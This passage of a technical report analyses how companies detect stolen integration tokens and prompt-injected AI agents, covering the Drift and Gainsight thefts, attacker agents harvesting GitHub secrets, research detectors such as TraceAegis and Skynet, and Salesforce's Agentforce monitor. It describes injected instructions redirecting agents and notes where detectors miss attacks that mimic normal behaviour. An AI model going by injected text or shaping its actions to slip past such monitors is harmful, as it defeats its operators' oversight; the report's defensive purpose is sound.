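Suppose a chatbot never needs more than 200 records an hour and its access is capped at that rate. If an alert came after six hours and somebody responded two hours later, a thief could take at most 1,600 records. Without a cap, the actual thief took the text of Cloudflare's cases in 202 seconds. The thief had looked up the service's usage limits, which Cloudflare interprets as preparation for staying unnoticed, but knowing about a cap does not help anyone get around it. The drawback is that if a successful advertising campaign brought ten times the usual number of visitors, the chatbot would stop working when the company most wanted it.

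Salesforce's fixed rules can also require a second proof of identity after a suspicious request, but this effectively blocks an unattended program, which can't provide one.

Learned baselines are more promising for integrations than for people. Okta points out that unusual access is much easier to detect when a program normally connects from a stable set of addresses. There are also fewer identities to watch. If a company has 50 integrations and each sends a new form of request on one day in a hundred, the company gets one novelty alert every two days on average, few enough for an analyst to investigate each one properly. The alerts will be less evenly spaced than that, because a vendor's update can change an integration's requests at all its customers on the same morning.

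For an identity as narrow as Drift's, it makes sense to set fixed rules first, because they need no warm-up period and take effect before the data leave. A baseline can then be used to detect unusual activity that the rules don't forbid, such as the integration's first read of a permitted object. Salesforce suggests exempting predictable spikes in an integration's activity, but exempting the whole account would also have exempted the thief's activity.

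Backup software is harder to restrict because its job is to read everything. In October 2026, an intruder used a credential from ConnectWise's backup service to access customers' Microsoft 365 data. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that the service needs access to mailboxes, files and directories, so neither a short list of objects nor a low cap would be practical. The intruder was still detectable by address, because the requests came from a hosting company instead of the private Azure addresses that the service normally uses. The intruder also moved from one customer to the next every few seconds.

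### Gainsight's old tokens

Three months after the Drift thefts, Salesforce noticed similar misuse of tokens that belonged to Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Gainsight's technology chief writes in *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* that somebody tested about 250 tokens in bulk on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, then used the working ones from 16 to 19 November to request customers' data. Salesforce saw that the requests carried Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's addresses, and it revoked all the tokens on 19 November.

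The bulk test came 25 days before the thefts, which is more warning than Cloudflare had. But if each token belonged to a different customer, each customer would have seen only one extra sign-in that day. Salesforce was much better placed to notice the test, because it could see all the sign-ins together. A detector that counts how many customers an integration's tokens reach from one new address could catch such a test.

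Gainsight's later findings cast doubt on the link between the tokens and the Drift thefts reported in TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*. A file that the apparent thieves sent to investigators held 285 tokens, created between October 2017 and August 2023, and Gainsight's systems had not held the full set at one time for more than two years. The company's logs go back only one year, so the investigators could not establish how anyone obtained the tokens.

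Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours. If it had done so earlier, a token that passed the test on 22 October would have stopped working by the next day.

### Faster alerts and faster thieves

Detection for integrations has improved since then. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (July 2026) describes alerts that the company developed after consulting Salesforce. The alerts use near-real-time events and trigger when a connected app uses a new address, object or endpoint (type of request). At Cloudflare, the sign-in on 12 August and the listing one second later might have triggered two of these alerts, if neither was normal for Drift.

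Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate for these alerts. Similar thefts have continued. In June 2026, a thief broke into Klue, which sells market intelligence, and used its credentials to query and copy customers' Salesforce data in the same way. Microsoft's article originally listed two network addresses that turned out to belong to a researcher studying such attacks, so alerts set on them would have flagged the researcher until Microsoft removed them from the article.

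Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), from November, reports that attackers now use AI agents built on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework, to search GitHub for application credentials and then act inside companies through those applications. These attackers use agents as tools, whereas the thief in the Drift thefts stole an agent's identity. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that the sign-ins came from a single address starting on 28 October, and that in one case the attackers took data from Azure's stores of files and credentials.

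Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by a company that sells protection against such leaks, describes an intrusion studied by Microsoft in which an agent was taking data from the victim's credential store five minutes after it began searching GitHub. The victim could have seen only the activity after the sign-in, so it had less than five minutes' warning. At Cloudflare, the Drift thief spent more than four days exploring. The two attacks had different targets, and the Drift thief may have been slow by choice, but a company can no longer count on days of reconnaissance before an export.

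The agent made a mistake that a detector could use. Its first batch of requests to the credential store failed because it specified the wrong version of the programming interface, and the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. An established integration normally uses the same version every time, so a burst of version errors is unusual, though a faulty software update can also cause one. An automatic pause at that point could have stopped the theft, but it would also have interrupted the real application if that was running under the same identity.

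A related campaign left clearer traces in its timing. *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026), by researchers at the security company Todyl, describes bursts of 24 sign-ins within 10 seconds, followed by retries every 11 seconds. The attacker tried the credentials of 45 applications at about 18 organisations, so each organisation may have seen only a few of the sign-ins in any burst. Fixed intervals are normal for programs, so a fixed interval is evidence of theft only if the real application has never used it before, or if it appears at several organisations from one address.

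## Detecting prompt-injected agents from their tool calls: experiments of 2025 and 2026

In the Drift thefts, the network address was often the best evidence, because the thief used Drift's identity from places where Drift did not normally run. A prompt-injected agent leaves no such evidence, because the real agent sends the unwanted request from its usual servers during its usual hours. A detector has to look instead for changes in the order of the tool calls, the tools and records they reach, or their arguments.

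### An invoice agent's extra call

Suppose a finance department has an agent that summarises invoices. Each morning it lists the new files in a folder, opens each invoice, looks up the supplier, writes one summary and emails it to the team. With 20 invoices, this takes 43 tool calls. One morning, the small print of an invoice includes a request to note the supplier's open day, and the agent adds the event to the team's calendar. The entry is harmless, but the agent treated a supplier's text as an instruction and did something nobody in the department had asked for.

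The agent made 44 calls instead of 43. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 8, the extra call adds about 0.1 to the z-score, too little to notice. The tool's name is better evidence because this agent has never used the calendar before. Other unrequested actions would be harder to spot.

| Unrequested action | What is new | What the detector has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a calendar entry | The tool | Tool names |
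| Emails the team before writing the summary | The order | The sequence of tool names |
| Sends the summary to the marketing team | The recipient | The email's arguments |

For an agent, the closest equivalent of a query's shape is the sequence of tool names in a run. Whole sequences make poor fingerprints, because a day with 21 invoices would already produce a new one, so some detectors store short stretches instead. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes each call by the tool and the three tools before it:

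(tⱼ₋₃, tⱼ₋₂, tⱼ₋₁) → tⱼ

With 15 tools, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 possible sequences of four calls, but the profile of a customer-service agent contained only 450. An unwanted call is therefore quite likely to produce a sequence that is not in the profile.

Dang's program, Praetor, learned a profile from 400 harmless traces (a trace records one run's tool calls). It blocks a call if the call's arguments, or the stretch of calls it belongs to, do not fit that profile. In a test on 100 other harmless traces, 2.0% of the tasks failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The traces came from ToolBench, a research benchmark, not from real use.

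Longer sequences of tool calls describe the agent's habits more exactly but make more harmless runs look unfamiliar. When Dang compared each call with the previous four tools, 3.2% of harmless tasks failed, and with the previous five, 7.1% failed. With this method, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against three agents with fixed routines, but 12.6% of the time against a research agent, whose normal behaviour varies much more.

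The sequence of an agent's tool calls cannot reveal an attack that changes only the recipient of an email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector with this problem. In harmless sessions with 13 language models, agents emailed their team a stored fact, such as a deadline. The detector flagged the sessions in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, because stealing data from an agent's memory involves the same two steps. Its false-alarm rate therefore depended mainly on how often a model consulted its memory first.

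### How TraceAegis builds a profile

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried to check both the order and the content of an agent's tool calls. Their program reads the log of a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The log contains each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a company may be unable to get from the agent's vendor.

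One of their test agents helps patients find the right clinic. It looks up the accepted symptom keywords, requests a recommendation, and fetches a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact the two departments in either order.

TraceAegis handles this by giving every tool a level. It starts from the tool's earliest position in any normal trace, then adjusts the levels until they fit all the traces. Tools that appear in either order share a level. Here the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and all the departments on level 3. It then splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics".

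A patient who needs two of 18 departments can produce 18 × 17 = 306 different sequences, but TraceAegis has to learn only 18 units to cover them all.

A language model then derives rules from the units. From one trace it might extract "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and from another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges them into one rule that accepts either symptom. TraceAegis first checks whether the units in a new trace have appeared before. If they have, the language model checks whether the inputs and outputs meet the rule's conditions. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the trace passes the first check but should fail the second.

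### What TraceAegis caught

The other test agent handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the responsible division, determines whether the budget is small or large, and submits the request through one of 48 tools. For each agent, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had a new sequence, caused by an improper request or by malicious text in a tool's response. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

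The table gives the results with three of the five language models tested. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test used 300 benign traces alongside the 300 abnormal ones, and the false-alarm rates in the last column are based on that count.

| Agent and language model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the model alone | False-alarm rate |
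|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.965 | 0.850 | 3.3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 97.0% | 0.948 | 0.865 | 7.7% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 72.2% | 93.3% | 0.814 | 0.666 | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 93.0% | 93.3% | 0.932 | 0.842 | 7.0% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 94.0% | 93.3% | 0.936 | 0.648 | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.739 | 0.512 | 22% |

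The profile improves detection. GPT-OSS-120B on its own detected 13 of the 150 purchasing traces that had a familiar sequence but wrong content, and it detected 130 as part of TraceAegis. The choice of model also matters, since Gemma raised false alarms on more than a third of the normal clinic traces.

Splitting traces into units was the most important step. Without it, F1 for the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Removing the rules lowered it only to 0.908, a surprisingly small drop. Recall without the rules was still 91.7%, so TraceAegis must have caught at least 125 of the 150 clinic traces whose sequence was supposedly familiar. Either the language model was still checking their content in some other way, or many of the sequences were less familiar than intended.

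The abnormal traces may also have been easy to recognise because their lengths differed from those of benign ones. Benign clinic traces contained 4.67 calls on average, compared with 3.41 for traces with a new sequence and 6.63 for traces with wrong content. A program that only counted calls might have caught some of the abnormal traces, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

All these traces came from requests that the researchers wrote for simulated services. The test closest to real use was an exercise at a technology company, whose staff attacked an agent that looks for software flaws. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, including runs in which the agent wrote its report before it had finished its checks. Liu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms TraceAegis raised on the agent's ordinary work.

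Each agent also needs its own normal traces, because a rule about knee pain is useless for judging a purchase request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, tested TraceAegis with a profile built from other simulated environments. It caught at least 94% of the anomalies in two collections but only 35% in a third, ATBench, which covers a wider range of attacks. A company with 50 different agents would therefore need 50 sets of traces, and would have to replace a set whenever an agent's job changed.

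### What metadata misses

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much using the content of tool calls improves attack detection. The main data set, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which someone had altered the tools' inputs, their responses, or both.

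The metadata version of the detector received each tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from the arguments that does not reveal their meaning. For the content version, a small language model converted the arguments and the response into 384 numbers each, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

Zavrak also split the data in two ways. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data, while a task-disjoint split reserves some tasks for the test. The results below are for one type of neural network and are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

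| Information | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the detector using metadata scores almost as high as the one using content does on new tasks, largely because it recognises the task from the set of tools each one uses. The Boston hospital researchers removed employees' names from their data to avoid a similar problem.

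XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and ignores the order of the calls, performed best on new tasks. It scored 0.975 with content, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and had a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. The best network that used the order scored 0.917, and a network that ignored it scored 0.896.

Tool names and order can still help detect other kinds of attack, since those in RAS-Eval mostly change the contents of calls and leave their sequence alone. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces in which attacks more often change the agent's actions. On AgentDrift, a simple model that only counted how often the agent used each tool scored 0.788 on new tasks, slightly better than its 0.777 on familiar ones. The usefulness of metadata therefore depends on whether the injected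 instruction requires a tool or an order that the agent does not normally use.

Detection based on content also has limits. In one test, Zavrak's network caught 87% of sessions with altered inputs and responses, but only 21 of 57 (37%) with altered inputs alone. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an agent that sends a normal email to the wrong person. Results were also much worse on ATBench, which has 2,084 tools and usually only two or three calls per session. The best method there scored 0.784, caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of benign sessions.

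The higher scores also call for caution because all the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, while the benign ones came from eight. A detector that reads content may partly be recognising how that model writes. Zavrak could not rule this out because the data included too few benign sessions from the same model.

### The privacy cost of content

The text that makes these detectors more accurate is often the most sensitive text in the system. For the clinic agent it includes patients' symptoms, and for the invoice agent it could include bank details. Logging this text creates a second copy that a thief could steal, and lets security staff read material they would not otherwise see. Secrets also accumulate easily in ordinary text, as the access tokens in Cloudflare's support cases show.

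Zavrak acknowledges that metadata may be the only option where privacy rules prevent a company from inspecting the content, and some companies already monitor agents without reading their prompts. A compromise is to record a few facts about the arguments, such as whether an email's recipient works for the company. This would distinguish the harmless status email from data sent to an outsider, but it would not reveal that the invoice summary had gone to marketing instead of finance. TraceAegis needs the full inputs and outputs, but a company can at least run an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B on its own computers so that the traces do not go to another firm.

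### Learning from normal traces alone

Companies have many benign traces from their agents but few examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues' detector, Skynet, trains only on benign traces. It represents each run as a network of steps, with links that show the order of the steps and the data passed between them. During training, Skynet also makes altered copies of benign runs. One copy might take data from an unexpected source, and another might retry a step too many times. The detector learns to tell these copies from the originals.

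Skynet then sorts the normal runs into 150 groups. The score of a new run is its squared distance from the centre of the nearest group:

score = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖²

Here z is the list of numbers that describes the run, and cₖ is the centre of group k. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit that fewer than 1% of the normal training runs exceed. With a single group, recall fell from about 95% to 66%, because normal work varies.

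Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 benign traces. When tested on 562 other benign traces, it raised five false alarms (0.89%). It also caught 57 of 77 indirect prompt injections (74%), in which the injected instruction arrives through something the agent reads. The benign traces all came from simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping, not from real use.

Skynet's reported false-alarm rate is much lower than TraceAegis's, but its test may have been easier. The benign test traces came from the same three environments as the training data, while the attacks came from separate collections, so an attack trace could look abnormal only because its source was unfamiliar. ATBench contains about 500 safe traces as well as attacks, but the reported false-alarm rate does not include them. Scoring them would have shown whether Skynet was detecting attacks or unfamiliar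 sources.

Zavrak also found that training a network on benign sessions before showing it any attacks did not help. With a tenth of the labelled sessions from RAS-Eval, this network scored 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one that skipped the benign training step.

### The same scores when attacks are rare

Half of the traces in the TraceAegis tests were abnormal, and 86% of the sessions in RAS-Eval were attacks. Successful injections are probably much rarer in real use, although nobody has a reliable figure. Applying Bayes' theorem to the reported rates shows how well the detectors would perform if 2% or 0.1% of runs were injected.

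| Detector and test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 93.3% | 7.0% | 21% | 1.3% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% | 1.3% |
| Zavrak's best method, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Skynet, indirect injections | 74.0% | 0.89% | 63% | 7.7% |

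If an organisation's agents made 10,000 runs a day and ten were injected, TraceAegis would raise about ten true alerts and 333 false ones, even at its best false-positive rate. Its F1 score would fall from 0.965 to about 0.05 because so few of the runs were injected.

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Skynet and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal samples, and no evaluation varied this share. In their own experiment, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks.

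That precision also depended on which harmless runs the test included. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. Precision would be 11.7% with only the ordinary runs and 3.9% with only the hard ones. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

### New tools and new data

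Agents regularly receive new tools, which can cause a detector that relies on tool names to raise many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained a network on sequences of tool names and general measurements such as response length. It flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when all the tools were familiar and 73.7% when they hid every tool name. Hiding some names at random during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless runs.

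Moving to a different collection of traces was a more serious problem. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real language models, where they scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself.

The data contained wording that distinguished attacked traces from benign ones but had little to do with the agent's behaviour. In AgentDrift, "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces but under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no benign trace. A detector that learned this wording would score very well on the benchmark but fail against an attacker who used other words.

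One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both collections. It needs no training on normal traces. A language model reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the newest call serves some purpose other than the user's. For the invoice agent, it would check whether a calendar entry helps to summarise invoices, much as a human reviewer would. It does not read the tools' responses, but it needs the user's request and the calls' arguments, so it still reduces privacy.

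AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with an open Llama model, but it flagged 17% of benign runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so its results there may be somewhat optimistic.

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to make the agent's behaviour look normal. Of the eleven evaluations, only Dang's tested such attackers, so the recall figures for the others may be too high.

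Abbasi and colleagues recommend that a company check a detector's alarm limit on its own traffic before trusting the alerts. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, which is more than the two TraceAegis scenarios contain together.

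## Salesforce's detector for customer-built agents

The detectors in those experiments judged traces that researchers had collected or written, while Salesforce monitors AI agents that its customers build and use. Customers build them on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and give each one its own instructions, tools and data. In March 2026, two of Salesforce's security data scientists explained how the company looks for misuse of these agents at [un]prompted, a security conference in San Francisco.

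In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. The system was a pilot that covered 55,000 organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day, according to a longer summary with the same title, made from the talk's transcript.

These figures work out to about 150 prompts a day for each active agent. If each agent belongs to one organisation and there are close to 12,000 agents, then most of the 55,000 organisations have no active agent on a given day.

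### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

Salesforce's detector uses records of what an agent did, such as the tools it called and the data it read. Salesforce doesn't inspect the prompts because they are customers' data.

The team mainly wants to catch people who get an agent to misuse its legitimate permissions. A filter that reads only prompts can miss this, because a harmless-looking prompt may lead the agent to read data it shouldn't. Even when a filter recognises a malicious prompt, the team considers the evidence too weak to block a customer's work automatically. According to Salesforce's website, customers can set their own rules for which prompts Agentforce allows.

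The team also decided against relying on fixed rules, because every customer builds agents differently. Salesforce doesn't know what each agent is for, so it has more trouble writing such rules than the customer does. For example, a shop that builds an agent to track parcels can, from the first day, forbid it to read payroll records.

The detector ignores the text of prompts and responses, so it probably misses some misuse that the text would reveal. In Zavrak's experiments, detectors that used only metadata did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Salesforce's records contain more than that metadata because they include the columns an agent reads. But the features the team described concern reading data, so the detector would probably not flag an agent tricked into emailing a normal summary to the wrong person.

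### Linking the user, the agent and the action

At first, Salesforce's engineering logs recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it. The security team therefore advises other companies to involve their engineers early and to log agents' actions as structured events instead of free-text debugging messages.

Birch, an invented furniture retailer, has an agent that handles returns. One day, the log shows that a customer-service supervisor's account read 700 customer records.

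| User | Agent | Action | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | None | Opens customer lists | 460 |
| Supervisor | Returns agent | Reads customer records in one session | 240 |

An investigator can see from the agent column that the agent read 240 of the 700 records, and can check whether it usually reads that many. Without the column, all 700 would appear under the supervisor's name, and the investigator would probably start by questioning her.

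The log still doesn't show whether she asked for those records, because an instruction hidden in a customer's email could have produced the same entry. Someone at Birch would have to read the session to find out.

### Three baselines for each session

Salesforce's detector compares activity with three baselines. The last column of the table gives the misuse that each is probably best placed to reveal.

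| Baseline | What it describes | Misuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User | What this person normally does | A thief using the person's account |
| Agent | What this agent normally does | Prompt injection, or an unauthorised new job |
| Organisation | What agents at this company normally do | Misuse of several agents at once |

The agent baseline is the main addition, because older systems usually profiled users and sometimes database tables. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a reference page based largely on the talk, argues that baselines for agents should produce fewer false alarms than baselines for people, because companies build agents for particular tasks and their behavior is therefore more predictable. This is plausible for an agent that handles returns, but less so for one that answers any question an employee asks. Dang also found in experiments that a research agent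 was harder to protect than agents with fixed routines.

The detector counts the agent's database calls in a session and measures what share of the available data the agent reads. These features help distinguish an agent that looks up one customer from one that copies the whole table.

Other features record whether the agent reads fields marked as personal information and how rarely agents read those columns. The formula for the rarity of an hour, log₂(1/p), also works for columns if p is the share of past sessions that read the column. For example, an email address column read in half of all sessions scores 1 bit, while a date of birth column read in one session in 4,096 scores 12 bits.

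The detector then calculates a z-score for each measurement and combines the scores to set the alert's priority. It updates the baselines daily with new sessions.

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* describes an anomaly on all three levels as "statistically near-impossible by chance". That would be reasonable if the levels were independent, but they overlap. If a company has only one agent, the agent and organisation baselines describe the same sessions. If one employee also does all the work with that agent, the user baseline may add little. The three levels are therefore most informative at companies with many agents and many users.

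### The same session at two companies

Suppose the supervisor at Birch normally reads 500 records a day, including those she reads through agents, with a standard deviation of 150. Her 700 records give a z-score of 1.3, which is unremarkable. The returns agent normally reads 40 records in a session, with a standard deviation of 25, so its 240 records give a z-score of 8.

Birch's agents only answer individual customers' questions. Their sessions average 30 records, with a standard deviation of 20, so a session with 240 is also very unusual for the company. Suppose the same thing happens at Alder, another invented retailer, where other agents compile mailing lists and stock reports. Alder's sessions average 180 records, with a standard deviation of 60.

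For simplicity, let the combined score be the average of the three z-scores, with an alert for any score above 4.

| Baseline | Birch | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Agent | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Organisation | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Only Birch gets an alert. That is the right result if Alder asked its returns agent to prepare a report. But if the cause was prompt injection, Alder gets no warning, because its other agents' heavy reading lowered the score.

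The supervisor's normal behaviour also lowers the score at both companies, even though the user of a prompt-injected agent often does nothing unusual. Using the highest of the three z-scores instead of the average would flag both sessions but also raise more false alarms.

A second agent at Salesforce turns the measurements behind each alert into a plain explanation. For Birch, it might write that the returns agent read 240 customer records in one session, six times its average, and that agents at Birch rarely read so many. The explanations are meant for customers, including investigators with no background in security or data science.

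The team chose a simple distance measure partly because a language model can explain it accurately, and accepted that a more complex method might have detected more. This seems sensible, since the customer usually knows best whether the work was legitimate. But a well-written explanation can make a false alarm more convincing, so it should include the numbers.

### Why the complexity score failed

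The team built a score for query complexity because it expected malicious users to need complicated queries to extract data. The score failed because the agents write the queries. To find late orders, one agent may write a long query that combines four tables, while another sends four short ones. This difference comes from the agents' design and isn't evidence of misuse. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports that simple measures, such as how often an agent was invoked and how often it read sensitive data, worked better and took far less effort to build.

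A complexity score may also miss data theft that uses simple queries. In the thefts from Snowflake's and Salesforce's customers, the thieves used queries such as `SELECT * FROM` a table and `SELECT COUNT() FROM Case`, which a complexity score would have ranked below many ordinary business reports.

*[un]prompted March 2026 Talks*, a list based on the conference's agenda, names query complexity as one of the detector's two main measures, but the team had dropped it by the time of the talk.

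Alerts on new query shapes have a similar weakness. A query's shape reflects both the data an agent requests and how it writes the query. New instructions or a new language model version can suddenly change how an agent writes queries, even if its job stays the same. A fingerprint for an agent that writes its own SQL should therefore include the tables and sensitive columns but ignore details such as how many tables a single query combines. Salesforce kept the more useful part of query shape by measuring how rarely agents read a column.

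Comparing each query's complexity with that of the same agent's past queries would correct for permanent differences between agents, but it would still raise false alarms whenever a customer redesigned an agent.

### The first 14 days

The team warns analysts to expect noisy alerts for about the first 14 days of a new agent's life. One reason is that a few days of activity give a poor estimate of the agent's usual variation. Suppose an agent's daily totals are independent and follow a normal distribution, and the detector flags any total more than three standard deviations above the mean. If it estimates both figures from *n* earlier days, the chance that it flags the next harmless day is

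P(T > 3 / √(1 + 1/n))

where T follows Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample.

| Days of history | Chance of a false alarm the next day | False alarms that day among 1,000 such agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 14 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Very many | 0.135% | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first two weeks, but after 14 days the false-alarm rate is still more than four times its long-run value. Two weeks include each weekday only twice and may not include the end of a month. An agent that helps close the books each month could therefore trigger no alerts during its warm-up period and then trigger one at its first month-end.

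When agents are short-lived, a larger share of them are in their warm-up period at any time. If customers used each agent for 140 days on average, a tenth of all agents would be in their first 14 days. Hiding alerts during those days would leave about 1,200 of 12,000 agents without this protection.

The team recommends explaining the warm-up period in analysts' instructions so that they don't lose trust in the detector on its first day. Until a new agent has its own baseline, those of its users and organisation could help if they are already established. Neither step solves the problem of an agent misused from the start, because the misuse would become part of its baseline.

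*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best length for a warm-up period. The best length probably differs between an agent that handles hundreds of similar requests a day and one that runs once a week, which would have only two runs in its first 14 days.

### Alerts that arrive the next day

At the time of the talk, the detector ran in daily batches, and its alerts came 12 to 24 hours after the activity. An early version combined several tables of metadata to describe each query. The team had already switched to a single table, which cut the model's retraining time by two-thirds.

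Most of the remaining delay was in detection. *Beyond the Chatbot* (Smith and Sharma, 2026) describes a separate group of Salesforce security agents that can get from an alert to containment in under ten minutes.

The thief at Cloudflare moved so slowly that an alert on the first listing, even delayed by 24 hours, would have come about 85 hours before the bulk export. But the alert will always come too late to stop someone who misuses an agent in a session of a few minutes.

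Salesforce planned to keep the baselines in fast memory and score sessions as they ran. If a session crossed a "statistically impossible" threshold, the system would end the session, revoke the agent's token or lock the agent without waiting for an analyst.

The name of that threshold is misleading, because a very high z-score means only that the old baseline no longer fits. Suppose an agent reads one record in almost every session, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its owner asks it to compare 11 orders, the z-score is (11 − 1) / 0.1 = 100, even though nothing is wrong. Changes to an agent's job could cause many such scores.

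Before offering automatic shutdown to customers, the team wanted to have colleagues attack agents in a controlled environment and to tune the detector until it caught the attacks. This would measure recall for those attacks, but not how often the system would shut down a legitimate agent. Salesforce could measure that by running the system on ordinary sessions for a few months with shutdown turned off and recording which sessions it would have stopped.

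In May 2026, automated response was still a future step for Salesforce's wider security operations. Levi's *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* describes an agent that does the first review of the company's several hundred daily security alerts. It agreed with human analysts on about 95% of past cases. Like overall accuracy, this figure can mislead, because most of those alerts may have been false. Levi does not say whether alerts about customers' agents go through this system.

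### Sixty thousand prompts for each alert

Dividing 1.8 million prompts by 30 alerts gives 60,000 prompts per alert. This ratio is very weak evidence of effectiveness. A program that picked 30 prompts at random every day would have the same ratio, and one that raised a single alert a day would have a ratio 30 times as high. *Prompt-Volume-to-Alert Ratio*, from the same reference site, treats a high ratio as a sign of effective detection, though it acknowledges that the ratio depends on the platform's size and the alert threshold.

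The number of alerts is also partly a choice, since the team recommends simulating different feature sets and tuning the detector until it produces the desired number. A low number may therefore reflect how many alerts the analysts can handle rather than how well the detector finds misuse.

The unit counted matters just as much. Thirty alerts a day is one for every 60,000 prompts but one for every 400 active agents. If the detector scored each of the 12,000 agents once a day and the scores were normally distributed, a limit of 2.8 standard deviations above the mean would produce about 30 alerts a day even with no misuse.

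Counting log entries would make the ratio look even better, because every extra entry would raise it even if the detector caught nothing more. *Prompt-Volume-to-Alert Ratio* cites an estimate by the security company Miggo that agents produce 10 to 20 times as much log data as people do in the same time.

These figures imply a manageable workload. If each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, 30 alerts take ten hours, a little more than one analyst's working day. Even if every alert were false, the system would wrongly flag at most about 0.25% of active agents a day, assuming one alert per agent.

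The talk gave neither the detector's precision nor its recall, and neither can be worked out from its rate of one alert per 60,000 prompts. If people misused ten agents on a given day, a detector that found nine of them with its 30 alerts would have a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%. One that found none with 30 alerts would have the same alert rate, but its precision and recall would both be zero.

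The team was working with other groups at Salesforce to judge past alerts, which should eventually give an estimate of precision. Estimating recall is harder because reviewers also have to look for misuse among the sessions that raised no alert. Even if they checked 3,000 of these at random and found no misuse, they could not rule out a rate of just under one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At, say, 300,000 sessions a day, that would be almost 300 misused sessions. Salesforce would also need its customers' help with the review, because it doesn't read the prompts that could settle doubtful cases.

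## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

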